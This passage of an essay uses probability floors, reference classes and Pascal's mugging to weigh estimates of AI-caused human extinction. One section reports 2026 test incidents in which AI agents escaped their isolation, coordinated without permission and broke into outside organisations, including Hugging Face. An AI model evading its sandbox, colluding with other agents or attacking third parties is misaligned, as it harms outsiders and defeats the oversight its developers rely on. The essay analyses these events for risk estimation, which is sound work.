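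The Neanderthals also had a long record of survival, but they died out after they met our species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that humans have many advantages, including living in a wide range of environments, but that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

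The natural limit cannot be used as a floor either, because it is the most that natural extinction risk could plausibly be, and the real figure might be far lower.

### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Alexander based the flaw rate on confident answers to trivia questions, which have nothing to do with disasters. He reports that people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time. Those who claim only a one in 100,000 chance of error are wrong 15% of the time, and those who claim one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they think.

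The figures for extreme confidence seem to go back to experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and said how certain they were of each answer. They were consistently overconfident, even when the researchers changed the question format, and were willing to bet money on their answers.

This is good evidence that feeling certain isn't enough to justify a probability of one in a million, but much weaker evidence that the chance of a catastrophe is anywhere near 5%.

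Alexander says the questions were true or false, so if you wrongly answer "true", the statement is false. The equivalent of the fallback probability is therefore 1, and a 5% chance of a mistake is also a 5% chance that the other answer is right. But for a safety argument, the 5% could at most be a flaw rate, which you would still have to multiply by a fallback probability.

Trivia experiments may also contain more misleading questions than ordinary life does, because psychologists who study error have no use for questions that everyone gets right. And people usually answer trivia from memory, while a safety report is a long written argument that other people can check.

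Practice also helps reduce overconfidence. Psychologists have found little or none among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service, who all regularly find out whether they were right. People who predict human extinction can't get such feedback. In this respect, both the AI sceptic who says "one in a million" and the person who says "10%" are more like trivia players than weather forecasters.

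A forecaster's record on other subjects doesn't help much here. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict. One always reports it, while the other applies a uniform floor and never reports less than 1%. The first is clearly better, but you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, or about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores.

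The opposite mistake is easy to detect. Under the first of those methods, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. So when forecasters aren't sure how small a risk is, they have a reason to report the higher end of their range, whether or not the risk is real.

### Where tiny probabilities are reasonable

Alexander accepted that one in a million is sometimes the right probability. It is right for lotteries, where the number of tickets justifies it, and he thought it was also right for the chance that somebody will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year.

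Because mathematicians might have made a mistake in proving the theorem, he looked at the record of similar theorems. He supposed that there are 5,000 great theorems which people have checked about as carefully as Pythagoras's and have known for 200 years on average. That makes a million theorem-years without a disproof. Laplace's rule then gives any one theorem about a one in a million chance of being disproved in the next year.

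The argument isn't perfect. If somebody had disproved one of those theorems, it wouldn't be on a list of great theorems. Still, it shows what sort of record a probability of one in a million needs. (A flawed proof doesn't make a theorem false, either. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the mistake, and four colours *are* enough.)

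The record against silly doomsday stories is even stronger. Nobody has tested whether stacking exactly 41 blue teacups in a bathtub ends the world, but every day people do things that nobody has done in quite the same way before. They must have done so many billions of times without ending the world. If stacking the teacups belongs in that class, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it ends the world below one in a billion, without any physics.

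An AI company could put training a new model in that class too, since nobody has done it before. But almost none of those billions of actions had a known way of causing a catastrophe, or experts who worried about them beforehand. Without the actions that nobody had any reason to fear, the class is far smaller and no longer supports a chance anywhere near as low as one in a billion.

Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, defends assigning tiny probabilities without a long record of past cases. He argues that in large systems, even complicated ones, probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1. Besides coin flips, he gives the example of large networks in which some pairs of points are linked at random. A route along the links that visits every point exactly once almost never exists when there are few links and almost always exists when there are many, with only a narrow range of link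 numbers in between.

The mathematics is correct, but it helps only if you know which side of the threshold the network is on. If there is a 1% chance that the network has enough links, the chance of a route is about 1%, however sharp the threshold is.

Chau had heard a similar objection from people in effective altruism, including Neel Nanda. They say that however large a system is, the person thinking about it is a small system and can be wrong at ordinary rates. Chau replies that historical patterns and mathematical models have evidence behind them, so a critic who wants to overturn them should offer contrary evidence or point to a definite flaw in the method. The pattern he has in mind is that scientific and industrial revolutions began with rapid innovation, then slowed long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

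He calls this pattern unbroken, but there haven't been many such revolutions. Even if there had been 20, and all of them had slowed down in time, Laplace's rule would give an almost 5% chance that the next one wouldn't. That is well above the 1% lower limit he was objecting to. One of his readers asked why a different precedent didn't count as evidence, in which *Homo sapiens* turned out to be smarter than the other hominids and exterminated them.

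### Picking the class that gives the right answer

With so many classes available, people may start with the floor they want and then look for a class that produces it. Alexander's example of how far this can go is an argument that the Pythagorean theorem has a better than even chance of being false, because most of Pythagoras's ideas, such as reincarnation and the wickedness of eating beans, have turned out to be false.

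The choice of past cases can change the floor by a factor of more than 1,000. Suppose two people agree that a safety argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed, but take the fallback probability from different averages in Freitas-Groff. The average for species that met a more capable species gives a floor of about one in 150, while the average for asteroids and other known extinction risks gives about one in 185,000.

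Freitas-Groff discusses this complaint as "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its favourite class. He finds it informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, the whole set suggests a reasonable range, and people can at least see which class somebody has to rely on to get a very high or very low figure. A contributor to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responds more bluntly to the charge that rates taken from historical trends are arbitrary, saying that the critic hasn't offered any other basis for estimating them.

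That reply is fair, but having no better method doesn't make a chosen class any less convenient for the person who chose it. There are ways to make the choice harder to rig.

One safeguard is to fix the class before seeing the result, as medical researchers do when they register what a trial will measure. A class such as "doomsday prophecies" also needs a definition of what counts as a prophecy, because with 20,000 failures instead of 200, Laplace's rule gives 0.005% rather than 0.5%. Everyone in the AI debate already knows roughly what results the popular classes will give, which weakens this safeguard. It would work better if the two sides agreed on the rules for membership and somebody else did the counting.

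People can also test a reference class by applying it to other claims. If you dismiss AI risk because prophecies of doom always fail, you also have to dismiss scientists' warning about mirror bacteria. If you accept a floor for AI risk because experts have often been wrong about what is possible, you have to explain why the same floor doesn't apply to perpetual motion.

Using several classes also helps, but only if the report includes the spread as well as the average. The plain average of the four weighted averages in the table is 2.7%, and their geometric mean is 0.32%, about an eighth as much. A reader who saw only one of these wouldn't know how much the result depends on the choice of average. Freitas-Groff gives a range of one in 10,000 to one in six for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070, and says he doesn't recommend these figures as the final word.

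## The same test applied to AI catastrophe and other doomsday claims

Two people who can't agree on a reference class can still put their own numbers into the floor formula and see which ones they disagree about. The table below puts numbers into the formula for AI and for three other ways the world might end this century: a particle collider makes a black hole that swallows the Earth; hostile aliens pick up a message beamed into space from Earth and come to destroy us; or our universe is a computer simulation and its operators switch it off.

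Each row describes someone who finds the safety argument convincing, so no flaw rate is above 10%. Multiplying the two low numbers in a row gives the low end of the floor, and multiplying the two high numbers gives the high end.

| Claim | Safety argument | Flaw rate | Fallback probability | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | AI systems will be tools that people can correct or switch off | 1% to 10% (illustrative) | 0.01% (illustrative) to 50% (sourced) | 10⁻⁶ to 5% |
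| A collider's black hole eats the Earth | The black hole would decay, and old stars show that it would be harmless anyway | 0.01% to 0.1% (sourced) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ (illustrative) | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Our messages attract hostile aliens | Aliens who could reach us could already detect us, so a message adds no danger | 1% to 10% (illustrative) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ (illustrative) | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Operators switch off our simulation | The universe has run for billions of years without stopping | 1% to 10% (illustrative) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² (illustrative) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ |

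Only three of the sixteen numbers behind these floors have a source. Two are the flaw rates that Ord and colleagues discussed for the collider, and the third is the 50% in the AI row. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, but it gives no timeframe. Readers can substitute their own numbers for the other thirteen.

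The alien row has a low fallback probability for a reason that doesn't depend on its safety argument. Neither the message nor the attackers can travel faster than light. If we send a message in 2026, only aliens within 37 light years could receive it and get here by 2100, which excludes nearly every star in the galaxy. The best-known message, sent from Arecibo in 1974, is heading for a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so it would take about 50,000 years for the message to reach anyone there and for them to get here.

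The simulation case is harder. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of people like us, almost none that could run them want to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The safety argument in the table relies on the universe's long record. But if we are in a simulation, the operators could have started it last week with our memories and fossils already in place. We know nothing about such operators, so we have no equivalent of the speed of light to keep the fallback probability down.

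The ranges for AI and the simulation overlap between one in a million and one in 1,000. So the critics are partly right, because the floor alone can't show that AI deserves more attention than the simulation's operators. To rank the two risks, people need to learn more about both factors, which they can do for AI.

### What a 10% chance of a flaw does to an AI forecast

Suppose the flaw rate is 10% and the fallback probability is 5%. The 5% is the median answer from a 2023 survey, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%.

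If a safety argument gives a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, the corrected figure is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.86%

The next table repeats the calculation for an argument that gives one in a million, and for a much lower fallback probability.

| Figure from the safety argument | If the fallback probability is 5% | If the fallback probability is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.86% | 0.36% |
| 1 in a million | 0.50% | about 1 in 92,000 |

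With a fallback probability of 5%, the forecast of 0.4% roughly doubles, while one in a million becomes one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher. With the lower fallback probability, one in a million rises only about elevenfold. The 0.4% actually goes down slightly, because the forecaster now thinks the catastrophe less likely without the argument than with it. (That would be a strange view to hold about an argument for safety.)

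The flaw rate matters much less than the fallback probability. Raising the flaw rate from 10% to 100%, which means giving up on the safety argument entirely, raises the floor tenfold, while raising the fallback probability from one in 10,000 to 5% raises the floor 500-fold. Most of the dispute about AI is therefore over the fallback probability. At a flaw rate of 10%, anyone who wants to keep the overall probability at one in a million has to believe that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 100,000 even if the safety argument fails.

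The 5% is the researchers' overall probability of catastrophe, not their probability if a particular safety argument fails. If a researcher thinks a sound safety argument would make catastrophe less likely, their overall figure is an average of a lower probability, for the case where the argument is sound, and a higher one, for the case where it fails. The higher one is the fallback probability, so for researchers who answered 5%, that figure is, if anything, too low an estimate of it.

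Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the same question was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such talks are probably more worried than most, and this group answered more than two years later. Some researchers at AI companies also give high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

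### Who puts the risk below 1%

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He explained why in a podcast interview, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument into premises. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and deal with problems as they come up. He says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that new techniques spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects that if an AI system tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

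The history of countermeasures is a good reason to expect people to cope with most failures of AI, but not with one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to develop a countermeasure. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, made this objection on the same podcast. Koçak and colleagues found that he and LeCun agree about what AI can do today and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Their disagreement about recovery is close to a disagreement about the fallback probability.

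The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a different reason in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it won't want to kill us because it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a newspaper interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the danger very unlikely for nearly the opposite reason. She doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

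Both arguments have a known possible flaw. A chess program isn't alive, but it still picks moves to capture your queen. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) follows Bostrom in holding that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If so, an intelligent AI won't necessarily be decent.

Experts are divided about these premises. Field surveyed 111 of them. 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only 35% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly. About 90% of the people he emailed didn't reply, and the survey measured opinions, not the chance that an argument is flawed. Still, it would be bold to give either argument only a 1% chance of being flawed.

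Some popular objections aren't safety arguments. For example, Swoboda and colleagues examine the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. That may be true, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, are the other well-known group with low figures. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. Seven people answered exactly zero, which is coherent only if the argument for safety can't be flawed or if a flaw in it couldn't lead to extinction. The middle 90% of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

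Correcting the 0.38% automatically would be a mistake, because it may be an overall probability rather than the output of one argument. A good forecaster has already allowed for being wrong. At a flaw rate of 10%, an overall probability of 0.38% is consistent with any fallback probability up to 3.8%.

Superforecasters tend to rely on historical trends, which usually serves them well but has sometimes led them to underestimate AI progress. In the tournament, their median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of whether AI will kill everyone.

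The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work through the question together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the worried experts gave 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures, from May and June 2026, are for the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, not for extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction from any cause was about a ninth as likely as a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Applying that ratio to the experts'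 figures gives a chance of extinction from AI of about 0.2% with slow progress and 1.1% with rapid progress. This conversion is rough, since AI may well differ from other dangers in how often a catastrophe of this size would lead to extinction.

These conditional forecasts are useful because they approximate a fallback probability. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. If a safety argument claims that AI will never be more than an assistant, and it fails because progress is rapid, the median expert thinks the risk is five times as high as in the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

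### When AI agents broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations during tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cyber-security evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic had already disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

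AI catastrophe, unlike the falling pencil, has at least the beginnings of a mechanism. Agents have already got around their isolation, worked together without permission and attacked outsiders. They did this without being alive, which counts against Andreessen's argument. A safety argument that depended entirely on keeping such agents isolated would now be wrong, so the fallback probability would apply in full instead of being weighted by a flaw rate of 1% or 10%.

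But killing everyone would take much more than breaking into a company's computers. The agents would have to keep running after people tried to stop them, obtain a means of mass killing, have a reason to use it, and leave no survivors. The Hugging Face attack is not evidence that AI systems can do any of this. OpenAI worked out within about a week that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. LeCun could fairly cite this as a case of people noticing a failure and responding to it.

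How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AI were safe. Suppose they were certain to happen in any world where AI eventually kills everyone, and had a 50% chance of happening in a world where it doesn't. Seeing them should then double a person's estimate of the odds of extinction. Someone who started at 5% would go to about 9.5%, and someone who started at one in 10,000 would go to about one in 5,000. The ratio between their estimates would barely change. If the incidents were 90% likely even in safe worlds, the person who started at 5% would go to only 5.5%.

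Someone who had been confident that AI agents would never do such things should raise their estimate much more. If they gave the incidents only a 1% chance in a safe world, their odds go up a hundredfold, so a probability of one in 10,000 becomes about 1%. They could instead decide that the 1% was too low and that break-ins are common even in safe worlds. That may be right, but they would have to admit that they had misjudged how AI agents behave.

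### Nordhaus, Weitzman and the asteroid

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman considered disasters so far outside experience that we can't estimate from data how bad they might get. In such cases the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

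Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let c be what people have left to consume after a disaster. When c is small, suppose its probability density is proportional to cᵏ and the loss of welfare is proportional to c¹⁻ᵅ, where α is greater than 1 and is higher the more people fear ruin. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0

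In one of his examples, k is 1.5 and α is 2.5. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is about 316 times less likely and about 32 times as bad, so worse disasters add less and less to the expected loss. In another, k is 1 and α is 3.5. Each further tenfold fall is 100 times less likely but about 316 times as bad, so the expected loss has no limit.

Nordhaus objected that this would prove far too much. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumption about welfare would require us to pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus also pointed out that many other unlikely events would have terrible consequences. He had concluded in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't cover a wide range of uncertain situations.

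Nordhaus used the asteroid example to object to treating a loss as unlimited, which makes every probability above zero large enough to act on. He suggested treating the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, so that the size of the probability matters again. The example isn't an objection to the argument-flaw floor, which wouldn't by itself set a lower limit on the asteroid's probability.

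Weitzman compared climate change with other possible catastrophes and thought it deserved more worry than they did, and he had evidence specific to climate. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, noted that carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years before industry, and had since reached 385. It had risen by 25 parts per million in the last ten years, more than it had ever risen in a thousand years in the past. He also looked at 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which typically gave a 5% chance of more than 6.4°C. Nordhaus disputed how he combined them, and Weitzman answered that he would find even a 2% chance disturbing. He also argued that methane released from thawing soils and the sea floor could make warming much worse, so the danger had "a real physical basis".

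This is how one would defend a scaled floor. Weitzman gave reasons for taking climate catastrophe seriously, and somebody worried about another catastrophe would have to match them. He didn't claim that every imaginable catastrophe deserves a minimum probability. Ensia's *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios* likewise recommends estimating probability, damage and cost separately for asteroids, pandemics, robots, strangelets and several other threats.

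But Weitzman also conceded that we can learn only so much from data about events outside our experience. Beyond that, we depend more than we might like on the probabilities we started with, which are largely subjective.

### Absurd or idle?

That concession is a problem for the argument-flaw floor. A uniform floor is absurd, but a scaled floor lets each person choose the fallback probability. LeCun can choose a tiny number and get a tiny floor, while Irving can choose 50% and get a high one. The floor therefore seems to reflect only the probabilities they started with, and neither has a reason to change his mind.

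One reply is that the floor still limits how much a single argument should change anyone's estimate. By the reasoning Alexander applied to cosmic rays, an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed can lower a probability tenfold at most. Suppose a reader gives AI extinction a 5% chance, then lowers it to one in a million after reading Andreessen's essay. That is a 50,000-fold drop, so the reader must think the essay has at most a one in 50,000 chance of being flawed. Hardly anyone would claim to be that sure of an essay about the future of technology.

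Five independent arguments with a 10% flaw rate each would justify the reader's move. But a 1% chance that all five share a false assumption, such as that AI will improve slowly, would keep the reader at about one in 2,000.

This reply works against people who have changed their minds. LeCun can answer that he never gave AI extinction a 5% chance, so he didn't need an argument to lower his estimate from there. If his earlier probability was already one in a million, he can keep it or go lower without violating the limit.

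He would still need a reason for the earlier probability, and it may turn out to be the same safety argument. One way to check is to estimate each step separately. Someone might give a 10% chance that some AI system will pursue a goal nobody intended, with enough ability to be dangerous, a 5% chance that people will fail to stop it if one does, and a 1% chance that everyone dies if they fail. Together these estimates imply a risk of at least one in 20,000, which is fifty times one in a million. Anyone who holds them has to change one or give up the one-in-a-million total.

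The formula doesn't settle which, and a determined sceptic can always lower an answer. But he then has to defend a particular claim, such as that people would almost certainly stop a dangerous system, and others can look for evidence about it. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about AI mostly disagree about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Researchers can investigate some of those disagreements, such as how agents behave when they escape a test, long before anyone knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

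The limit also applies to pessimists. Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligent system is impossible, much like building a perpetual motion machine. Suppose his argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe if it is. Then the chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 9.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 90.5%. To keep his 99% estimate of catastrophe, he would need to think the chance of a flaw is about 1% or less, or be nearly as pessimistic without the argument as he is with it.

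The limit has almost no effect in the simulation case. Most people have never settled on a probability that the simulation's operators will switch it off, so they have no earlier figure for an argument to change.

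## Does a scaled floor still lead to Pascal's mugging?

A scaled floor can be very low, but it is hardly ever zero. Someone who wants money for an absurd cause can therefore accept a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and describe a catastrophe big enough to make up for it. This relies on premise 5 of the objection, that we must act on any probability above the floor once the stakes are high enough, and scaling the floor does not refute that premise.

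### A stranger asks for your wallet

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. In his example, as quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3↑↑↑↑3, with a fourth arrow, is vastly larger still.

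Yudkowsky was thinking of formal methods that favour simple hypotheses, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Each extra bit of program halves the probability, but the stakes can grow much faster than the probability falls. Going from 3↑↑3 victims to 3↑↑↑3 might take ten extra bits, which would make the threat about 1,000 times less likely. The number of victims would rise from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe.

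In *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue from 2009, Bostrom replaces the threat with an offer. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back twice as much the next day. Pascal declines. The mugger raises his offer to 100 livres, but Pascal thinks there's only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them, so the offer is worth a tenth of a livre. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres. At the same odds, that would be worth 20 livres, twice what the wallet holds, but Pascal answers that he trusts the bigger promise much less. Baumann observes in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that the mugger doesn't object to this answer.

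Instead, the mugger says that he has magic powers from the Seventh Dimension, and asks how likely he is to use them to keep *any* promise he might make. Pascal settles on one in 10 quadrillion. With that probability fixed, the mugger can always promise enough to make the trade look worthwhile. For example, a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth 100 days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

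Pascal's mugging leads to a conclusion as odd as that of Pascal's Wager, but without relying on an infinite reward. The mugger insists that his powers are finite.

### Why a lower probability doesn't stop him

If N lives are at stake and the claim has probability p, the expected loss is p × N. As N grows, the expected loss stays small only if p shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. Estimating the flaw rate and the fallback probability separately makes p smaller for sillier claims, but it doesn't tie p to N.

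The story about 41 blue teacups in a bathtub has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so the expected loss is negligible if the teacups kill only the people alive today. If they also prevent 10³⁰ future lives, the expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives. The person telling the story can add those future lives without any new evidence.

Doubting the whole calculation doesn't help much. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities. But suppose Pascal decides there is a 99.9% chance that his sums are wrong and the offer is worth nothing. That divides the offer's expected value by 1,000, and the mugger can make up for it by offering a payoff worth 1,000 times as much.

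Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give the mugger a more difficult victim. Their Pascal refuses to name one probability for every possible promise. He offers a formula, in which the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is

1 / [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

However many days the mugger promises, the promise is now worth less than a millionth of a day.

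The mugger then says that whenever he promises x days, his boss will have 2ˣ other people silently promise the same. If their promises are as credible as his, an offer of 40 days is worth more than 40,000. Even if Pascal gives the story about the boss a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, an offer of 100 days is still worth more than 100,000. He can avoid this by using a formula in which the probability shrinks exponentially as the offer grows. But when the mugger asks why he didn't start with that formula, Pascal can give no reason for it except that he wants to keep his wallet.

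The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason, the "leverage penalty", which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes. If one person controls the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position. So your chance of being that person should start at about 1/N, which cancels out the factor of N in the stakes.

This does block the mugging, but Yudkowsky objected that no evidence a human being could ever see would overcome a penalty of one in 3↑↑↑↑3, even if the stranger tore open the sky. The penalty also affects ordinary claims about the future. If 10¹⁰ people are alive now and 10³⁰ will live later, the chance of belonging to the generation that decides everyone's fate starts at one in 10²⁰. Saving the future is then worth about 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, no more than the number already alive. People who think we live early in human history will say they have evidence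 to overcome that penalty, and they may be right.

### Could refusing be just as dangerous?

The probability that the stranger is telling the truth isn't quite what Pascal needs. He needs to know what paying would change. For a catastrophe X with N lives at stake, the expected number of lives that an action saves is

N × [P(X | you don't act) − P(X | you act)]

If the two probabilities are equal, the size of N makes no difference.

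Ord and colleagues relied on this when they answered that holding on to a pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed similar tests for arguments that rest on a mere possibility. He suggests asking whether the action might just as well have the opposite effect, and whether the same effect might come about without the action. The pencil story fails both tests, because an unknown process that starts when a pencil falls is no more credible than one that stops when a pencil falls, or one that has nothing to do with pencils.

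Hiller and Hasan apply the same idea to the mugger. In their story, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has insisted that Pascal can't give zero probability to anything possible. He drew attention to a remote possibility that favors paying and left out the remote possibilities that favor refusing.

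This is the right way to think about the problem, but the balance has to be extremely exact. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ if you refuse and is one part in a thousand less likely if you pay. The difference is 10⁻¹⁸, and with 10³⁰ lives at stake that is still 10¹² expected lives. The two probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10¹⁵ to bring the expected difference below one life.

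Even if nobody knows which probability is larger, the gains and losses average out to zero only if Pascal thinks paying is exactly as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. If he leans just 51 to 49 towards thinking that it helps, the expected gain is still 2% of the 10¹² lives, or 20 billion.

The mugger's request may itself upset the balance. Hiller and Hasan argue that it counts against him, since a being with vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. If such beings are a thousand times less likely than ordinary people to ask for one, the request lowers the chance that he has these powers from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹. That alone doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can add more zeros to his offer. The balance depends on whether a powerful being who did ask for a wallet would be kinder to people who handed it over. The mugger has said that he would, and a promise is usually at least weak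 evidence of what someone will do. Hiller and Hasan think that the two sides still balance given the evidence Pascal has, though their stranger admits that if they didn't, perhaps Pascal should pay. Yudkowsky didn't think that cancellation solved the problem, and had no satisfactory solution of his own.

A mugger can also make his case without claiming magical powers. In Balfour's (2021) *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. On this reasoning, even the smallest decisions should serve the distant future. Hiller and Hasan admit that their reply works here only if the risks are symmetrical, which they believe at least some are.

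Cancellation does reveal a gap in premise 5, because the floor formula gives a minimum for the risk but not for the good that an action does. Doubt about a safety argument can only push a tiny probability up, since a probability can't go below zero. But the good an action does depends on the difference between two probabilities, which can be negative. If Pascal's argument that paying makes no difference is flawed, paying might help or do harm, and the chance of a flaw doesn't show which. Anyone who demands money must therefore give some reason to think that the money will help more than it hurts.

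For some small risks that is easy. Hiller and Hasan's example is driving a car, which adds slightly to global warming. The emissions could somehow make the world better, but they are more likely to make it worse, so the two chances don't cancel. Work on AI safety is harder to judge. It could plausibly help, but people in the field suspect that some of one another's projects make a catastrophe more likely. Unlike with pencils, though, people can at least argue about which projects those are.

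### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler defence is to ignore any probability below some threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad's essay on the time of carols, lists three proposed thresholds: around 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Émile Borel and, more recently, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Any of the three would let Pascal refuse a mugger who has a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance of keeping his word.

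The higher thresholds would also rule out many ordinary precautions. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it's fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience. Ord and colleagues note that governments spend large sums assessing asteroid risks, though experts put the chance of a large impact at about one in a billion per year.

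That asteroid figure is a thousand times below Borel's threshold, but it is based on astronomy. Pascal made up the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion under pressure, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of a billion. It seems sensible to act on a low probability when good evidence supports it, but not on a number like the mugger's.

Another difficulty is that the same risk can be above or below a threshold depending on how you divide it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might hit Pascal over the head in ten seconds and one quadrillionth, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility has a negligible probability, but Pascal sensibly steps back because their combined probability is not negligible.

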